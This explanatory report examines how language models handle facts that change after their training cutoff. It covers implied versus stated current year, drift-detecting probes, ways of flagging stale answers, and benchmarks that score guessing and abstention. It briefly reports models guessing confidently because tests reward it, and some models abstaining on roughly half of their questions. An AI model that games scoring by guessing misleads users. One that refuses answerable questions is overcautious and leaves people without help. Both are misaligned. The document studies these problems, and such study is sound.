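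Llama 3.3 70B made the more dangerous mistake of claiming to know values until early 2023, even though its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. Its stated cutoff is December 2023, so a user who relied on either that date or the model's claims would have trusted answers no better than guesses. Month-end prices and statistics are rarer than major news, so the model's knowledge of big events may well extend further. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models also fail to express doubt about events near their cutoffs.

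### What today's date is

A model's parameters can't contain today's date. A product's operator can easily add the date to the model's instructions, but the model also has to use it.

In one set of experiments in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as current. The first was to ask the model what year it is. The second used verb tense. A model usually continues "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "will". They took the implied current year to be the first year for which the model was more likely to use present and future verbs than past ones.

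In 13 models trained only to predict text, the implied year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. The stated year came from later training. A small OLMo 2 model gave widely different years before that training when the researchers varied the question, but afterwards it always gave 2023, its cutoff year.

The researchers then told models that it was some other year, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo 2 trained to use such an instruction stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its implied year matched only 1.7% of the time. Among newer models, Qwen3.5-9B always stated the given year, but its implied year matched in only 1% of cases, while Qwen3.5-27B's matched in 53%. Retraining OLMo 2 on text with shifted dates changed the stated year in all eight attempts, but made the implied year match in only one. Editing the parameters could change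 either year, but no single edit changed both.

Most of these years are far from the present, whereas an operator needs to move the date forward by only a year or two. The grammar test also measures verbs, not outdated answers. But Qian and colleagues found a similar result with facts, that an instruction about the date can change what a model states about time without changing the answers it gives. When they told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, the share of values it claimed to already know fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed.

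### How long ago the model last checked

An AI agent also has to judge how much time has passed since it looked something up. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, 2025) wrote conversations for 76 settings, from stock markets to published specifications. Each conversation ended with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier result or by checking again. The researchers varied how much time passed before that question, asked at least five people which response they would prefer, and kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

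The score gives equal weight to cases in which people wanted a new check and cases in which they didn't, so guessing scores 50%. The best of 18 models scored just over 55% when the conversation included no times, and none exceeded 65% when every message had a timestamp. Timestamps made most models check more often, whether or not people wanted a new check.

Models also checked more often in longer conversations, so they may use the number of messages as a rough measure of age. Qwen3 models included a timestamp in fewer than 4% of the thinking texts they generated before deciding. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports a related problem in negotiations lasting four to six minutes, where telling agents how much time remained changed the outcome.

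These models are mostly from 2025 or earlier. The weakness seems fixable. A general reminder that time had passed did almost nothing, but instructions with worked examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably. When Cheng and colleagues trained small open models on some of the settings, the models' scores on the other settings rose sharply.

### Signs of change inside the model

A model's internal states may contain information about change that its answers don't show. Elbadry and colleagues looked for this information in six models with two to nine billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They wrote 3,511 questions covering 1,342 facts about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. They count a fact as drifted if its recorded answer changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026. Comparing each model's answers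 with the record gives five main categories, shown here with answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Category | Has the fact drifted? | The model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Right | Carney as head of the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | Someone replaced before the cutoff | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 |
| Stale-recall | Yes | Someone replaced before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 |
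| Obsolete-current | Yes | Whoever held the post at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Someone not in the record | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 |

Anachronism, stale-recall and obsolete-current answers are all stale, but many errors about drifted facts were not. Llama-2 gave 355 stale answers to questions about these facts and 864 answers that matched nobody in the record. Gemma 2 9B, a newer model, gave 127 and 135. Small models had often never learned who held these posts, so a warning that the answer may have changed would have understated the problem.

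To detect drift, the researchers trained a linear probe on each model. A probe multiplies every number in the model's internal state by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Training adjusts the weights so that drifted facts get high scores and other facts get low ones. They trained each probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise a probe could do well just by detecting whether a question mentioned a late year.

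They measured success with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question about a drifted fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question about an unchanged fact. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.93, while methods based on the model's confidence or on internal signs of truthfulness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. One of these methods, semantic entropy, asks the same question several times and checks whether the meaning of the answer varies. It misses many stale answers because a model can repeat an old name every time. The low scores are unsurprising because these methods were designed to find other kinds of error, but they do mean that a model's confidence is not evidence that its answer is current.

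Another set of probes, meant to separate stale-recall answers from confabulations, scored between 0.89 and 0.99. This distinction would help tell users what kind of error to expect. But the evidence is limited for some models. Qwen 2.5 gave only 18 stale-recall answers in the entire dataset.

### What the probe could be detecting

A model trained in 2022 can't contain the result of a 2024 election, so a probe that identifies later changes must be relying on something else. How often a post changed hands in the past doesn't seem to fully explain the probes' performance. On the facts that the constant-rate formula could rank, the probes averaged 0.91, compared with 0.71 for the formula. The probes also scored 0.78 on facts with no recorded change before the cutoff.

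The probes also scored between 0.81 and 0.93 within each of the four kinds of fact, so learning that coaches change more often than owners doesn't fully explain their scores. Relying on the year in the question doesn't fully explain them either, because removing words about time lowered the average only from 0.92 to 0.88.

More plausibly, the probes pick up signs that a particular change was coming. Text from before the cutoff may mention that a governor's last term ends in January, that a coach has lost eight matches in a row, or that a company is looking for a buyer. The probes did better on facts whose holders were mentioned more often in dated text, which fits this explanation. AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most mentions and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest, as estimated from a large open collection. Some models may also have seen a little text from after the cutoff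 that the researchers assumed, in which case a few of the changes would have happened before the training data ended.

Elbadry and colleagues cite another test as evidence that the signal depends on what each model learned. They asked two models the same questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of cases. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff, so the difference in scores may come partly from the probes. One comparison also used 985 questions, more than a fifth of the dataset, so it may have included facts used to train the probes.

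Posts left vacant by sudden deaths would make a better test. Text written before the cutoff can't contain signs of a coming accident, so a probe that detects signs of a coming change should do worse on these posts than on those with a scheduled election. If it did equally well on both, the result would probably be due to a flaw in the data.

The models kept giving old names when asked about facts that the probes flagged, so they didn't seem to use the signal, whatever it is. A developer would have to read the signal with separate software or train the model to use it.

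### Deciding which answers to check

A drift score can help decide which answers to look up when checking all of them would be too slow or expensive. The researchers ranked the test questions by several scores and checked the top 20% against the dated records.

| How the questions were ranked | Share of stale facts caught | Share caught among facts with no earlier change |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 20% |
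| Uncertainty about the first token | 45% | 44% |
| Past rate of change | 49% | 20% |
| Drift probe | 63% | 48% |

The 45% for uncertainty is surprisingly high given its AUROC of only 0.53, so the comparison may depend a good deal on how the test is set up. In another version of the test, limited to questions where the model named someone in the record, the probe caught 66% of the stale errors and no confidence-based method caught more than 34%.

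Ranking facts by their past rate of change is less accurate than the probe, but it works with any model and needs only a dated history of each fact. The probe needs access to the model's internal states, which for most commercial models only the developer has. It is also barely better than simple uncertainty for facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, which probably include many rare facts.

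It's unclear how well the method would work in the largest current models, which have hundreds of times as many parameters as these six. The method does carry over to some other kinds of fact. When the researchers extended the dataset to 18 kinds and tested each probe on a kind it had not been trained on, AUROC averaged 0.82. All 18 came from Wikidata, though, and concerned things like posts, titles and ownership. Training a probe for phone numbers or prices would take thousands of dated examples of them changing.

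## How should a model signal that an answer may be out of date?

Even a model that could perfectly detect which of its answers may be out of date would have to express that uncertainty in a way that helps people decide what to do. A single percentage isn't enough, because it doesn't show why the answer might be wrong.

### Two reasons for doubt

A model's answer from memory can be wrong because the model never learned the fact or because the fact has since changed. The table uses the survival formula to separate these two causes for a model whose knowledge ended a year ago. The recall probabilities and fact lifetimes are illustrative.

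| Fact | Chance that the model recalls it as of its cutoff | Mean lifetime | Chance that it hasn't changed | Chance of a right answer today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's name | 95% | 3 years | 72% | 68% |
| Clinic's phone number | 20% | 5 years | 82% | 16% |
| Shop's price | 30% | 6 months | 14% | 4% |

Suppose the model also has a 68% chance of recalling a museum's founding year. The figure is the same as for the minister, but the user needs different advice. A reliable source of any age will settle the founding year. An old source on the minister may repeat the former minister's name, so the user needs a recent one. The clinic's number is a different case because the model probably never learned it and is likely to make one up.

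A model's confidence mostly reflects whether it learned the fact. Elbadry and colleagues found that confidence is a poor guide to whether the fact has since changed. A model can therefore be rightly 95% sure who was minister at its training cutoff while having little evidence about who is minister now.

### Five possible responses

A model that doubts its answer can abstain, hedge in general terms, date the answer, name a source to check, or search before answering.

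| Response | Shop's price | Clinic's phone number | Minister's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Loses little, since the old price is rarely still right | Prevents a call to a stranger | Withholds a name that is right two times in three |
| Hedge in general terms | Adds little, since people know that prices change | Hides the risk that the number is fabricated | Doesn't show how old the information is |
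| Date the answer | Gives a rough idea of the cost | Can make a fabricated number look documented | Lets the user consider what has happened since |
| Name a source to check | The shop's website | The clinic's website or an appointment letter | The government's list of ministers |
| Search first | Necessary for a current price | Works if the search finds the clinic's own page | Quick and usually reliable |

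Abstaining reduces errors. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the subject correctly in 38.8% of questions. Llama abstained on about 31% and was wrong on 30%, while Gemma abstained on under 3% and was wrong on 59%. But some models abstain so often that they become much less useful. GPT-OSS-20B declined to answer 56% of the questions, and GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model also explains where to find reliable information.

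Naming a source is often useful even when the model has no answer, because where to look usually changes less often than the fact itself. A clinic may change its phone number several times while keeping the same website. But contact points can also disappear. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the instructions the company adds to some conversations with that model, tells Claude not to refer people with eating disorders to the American helpline NEDA, which has closed permanently, and names another helpline instead.

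Dating an answer works well for the minister because most people know roughly how long ministers stay in office and may remember a recent election or reshuffle. But the date has to be right. If Llama 3.3 70B had labelled its answers to Qian and colleagues' questions with its stated cutoff, the answers would have looked more than two years more recent than they were. It is safer to give the date of the evidence than the cutoff date, and better still to give an end date if there is one. "Her term ends in January 2027" is easier to act on than "she took office in 2023". Similarly, stating when a document expired helped models to reject it.

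Searching first is the only one of the five responses that can supply a new answer. It takes time and money, and it can return an old page, so the user may still need the result's date and source. Without search, the model should probably answer the question about the minister with the name, the date of the information and a source to check. For the clinic's number, it should probably abstain and name the clinic's website.

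All of this assumes that people act on the information in a warning. An experiment could test this by giving people the same outdated phone number with a general hedge, a date or a named source, and counting how many in each group check it before calling. It should also include numbers that are still correct, because a warning that makes people check every number could prevent errors but waste more time than it saves.

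### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because developers train and choose them using tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

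The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit. A developer could add a separate test that rewards honesty about uncertainty, but a model that always guesses would still score higher on those nine than one that admits uncertainty. Search doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing can still earn points whenever a search finds no clear answer.

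The same grading doesn't reward a model for putting a date on its answers. A right-or-wrong grader may accept both "the minister is Smith" and "the minister was Smith in May 2026" and give them the same mark, or it may reject the second for not answering the question.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. They call this threshold t, which here has nothing to do with time. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a chance p of being right, its average score for answering is

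p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if p is greater than t. The table applies this rule to the minister's name, which has a 68% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for giving the minister's name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.28 |
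| 0.9 | 9 | −2.20 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile above a confidence of two thirds, so a model would score slightly more by naming the minister than by abstaining.

Some school and university entrance exams have long used such penalties, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks, not only special tests of hallucination, to state the threshold in each question's instructions. A well-behaved model would then answer fewer questions as the threshold rises. Researchers could check this by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

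Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the situation. A rough calculation shows how much the harm can vary. Suppose the user would otherwise spend C minutes looking the fact up. A right answer saves C minutes, and a wrong one takes up H minutes more than looking it up would have. The model should then answer if its chance of being right is above H/(H + C). The times below are illustrative.

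| Fact and use | Time to look it up | Extra time lost if the answer is wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's price, before a special trip | 1 minute | 20 minutes | 95% |
| Clinic's number, for a routine appointment | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 83% |
| Clinic's number, for an urgent problem | 2 minutes | 60 minutes | 97% |
| Minister's name, in conversation | 1 minute | 1 minute | 50% |
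| Minister's name, on a formal letter | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 97% |

Only the minister's name in conversation is reliable enough to use without checking. If 100 people checked the name before mentioning it to a friend, 68 would find it correct and waste a minute each, while 32 would catch an error and save a minute each. A warning that made them all check would therefore waste more time than it saved. If the same people were writing formal letters, the checks would still waste 68 minutes but would save 960. A model often can't determine which use the person has in mind. This favours giving the name with the date of the information, so that the user can decide whether to check it.

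### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of one point in *AA-Omniscience*, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The original version, released in November 2025, has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models answer without search, under instructions to answer only if they are confident. The firm reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and two other measures:

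net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + unanswered)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, and a partial answer or none to the other half.

The table shows three models from the 2025 results and one from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version. The firm published two of the three figures for each model, and the third follows from the formulas.

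| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort, v1.1) | 79% | About 57% | 67 |

Opus 4.1 answered slightly fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 but scored better because it guessed less often. Haiku 4.5 guessed even less, but answered too few questions correctly to reach a positive score. In 2025, a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. Models have since improved a great deal, probably by more than the table shows, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it.

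Fable 5.2 has the highest net score of any model, yet its hallucination rate is higher than Opus 4.1's. Fable 5.2's rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%, because the published figures are rounded. It still answers far fewer questions wrongly (about 12%, against about 31% for Opus 4.1), because it fails on only 21% of all questions.

Some other current models guess far less often. Artificial Analysis lists a 4% hallucination rate for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Readers also need a model's accuracy to interpret these rates. At a 4% hallucination rate, a model with 80% accuracy would answer about 1% of all questions wrongly and one with 40% accuracy about 2%, but the first would give twice as many right answers.

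LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate after the two Gemini models, at 8%. Judging by its name, it has fewer than two billion parameters. A model that small can't have learned many of these facts, so a low rate is evidence of caution but little evidence of how much a model knows.

A high hallucination rate can result from sensible behaviour. Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions, and its confidence is accurate. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the model should answer every question. It will get about 60 right and 40 wrong, for a net score of about 20, compared with 0 if it abstained, but its hallucination rate will be 100%.

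Which model is best also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. An imaginary model with an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 4% would give wrong answers to only 2% of the questions. With a penalty of one point, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the imaginary model scores 48. With a penalty of three, they are almost level, at 43 and 44. With a penalty of nine, Fable 5.2 falls to −29 and the imaginary model scores 32. Fable 5.2 might do better if it were told about the higher penalty, since it could then abstain more often.

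These results provide little evidence about stale answers. Artificial Analysis took the questions from up-to-date sources, and fewer than 2% of the questions in the original version depended on information first published in 2025. The test therefore mainly measures whether a model recognises that it never learned something. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% could still confidently name someone who left office last month as the current minister.

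### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It lists outdated information as one cause of uncertainty and tells models to express doubt whenever doing so would or should change what the user does. That is close to the calculation above, where the need for a warning depends on the chance of an error and its cost. The document also ranks possible outcomes, from best to worst:

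1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Assigning points to this ranking shows when hedging is better than abstaining or answering plainly. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −1 and −3 points. Abstaining is then best below a confidence of about 59%, hedging is best between 59% and 87%, and a plain answer is best above 87%. The model's confidence in the minister's name is 68%, so it should hedge. Different values would move the boundaries, but this kind of scoring gives a model a reason to hedge, which right-or-wrong grading and a single penalty do not.

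OpenAI tells models not to express confidence as a percentage unless someone asks, and suggests phrases such as "if my information is up to date". In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. In the approved response, the model searches the web and gives about 6.97 million, with a source and a date in January 2025. OpenAI rejects a response that the population is "currently" 6.11 million according to the 2022 census, because that knowledge is probably out of date. But the approved figure is 14% higher, and a population could hardly grow that much in under three years, so most of the difference must come from how the two sources count or estimate people. The rejected response wrongly presents a 2022 figure as current, and a reader would understand the difference better with both figures, their dates and their sources.

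This is a statement of intent, and the document acknowledges that OpenAI's models don't yet follow it fully. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Anthropic's instructions to Claude Opus 5 include the current date and give the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff. When someone asks about current events or office-holders, Claude should give its latest information, say that it may be outdated, and point to web search. It should neither confirm nor deny later events that it can't check. It may also mention its cutoff when relevant.

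The rules are stricter where errors could do serious harm. If a parent asks how much of an over-the-counter medicine to give a child, Claude must look up the product's label. If it can't find the label, it must not give a dose from memory and should refer the parent to the package label, a pharmacist or a doctor.

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only a version used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search use other instructions, and none of these prompts apply to the API. The published text therefore covers what Claude should do when it can't search, but not how it should decide whether to search. This makes the comparison with OpenAI's Paraguay example uneven, because that example assumes the model can search.

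Developers can also put a changed fact in the model's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and gave the date of the inauguration. Without that line, the model would deny that Trump was president, because its cutoff was old and it knew about his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the line for Claude 4.7, which had a newer cutoff. Adding facts to the prompt works for a few prominent ones, but there are too many changing facts, such as clinics' phone numbers, to list them all.

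### Warning about everything

Attaching the same warning to every answer would be the simplest policy, but its main flaw is that users couldn't tell from it which answers to check. The warning would be just as prominent for the capital of Germany as for an air fare, and people may learn to ignore it. OpenAI and Anthropic also try to limit caveats. OpenAI's release notes describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback, and Anthropic instructs Claude in its prompt to keep disclaimers brief.

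Suppose a product gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them about changeable facts, and 50 of those 200 are out of date. If it warned on every answer, 950 of the warnings would be needless. If it instead warned on 90% of the answers about changeable facts and 10% of the others, it would give 260 warnings and catch about 45 of the 50 outdated answers. About one warning in six would then be justified, instead of one in 20. This accuracy seems achievable, since Pletenev and colleagues' small classifier was good at telling changeable questions from stable ones.

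Defenders of blanket warnings can point to the five outdated answers that the selective policy misses. If people learn that doubtful answers carry a warning, they may take an answer without one as current. A missed error could then do more harm than in a product that never gave warnings. Models are also likely to miss more outdated answers about rare facts, because they have little evidence of how often those facts change.

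A general notice could cover some of these misses without adding a warning to every answer. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* explains that models may not know about events after their cutoffs, but few people are likely to read a help page before asking for a phone number. A short notice beside the text box would reach more of them. The product can warn much more readily about facts where an error would do the most harm. Warning about every clinic phone number the model gives from memory would cause some needless checks, but each takes only a minute or two, and the model could still name the capital of Germany without a warning.
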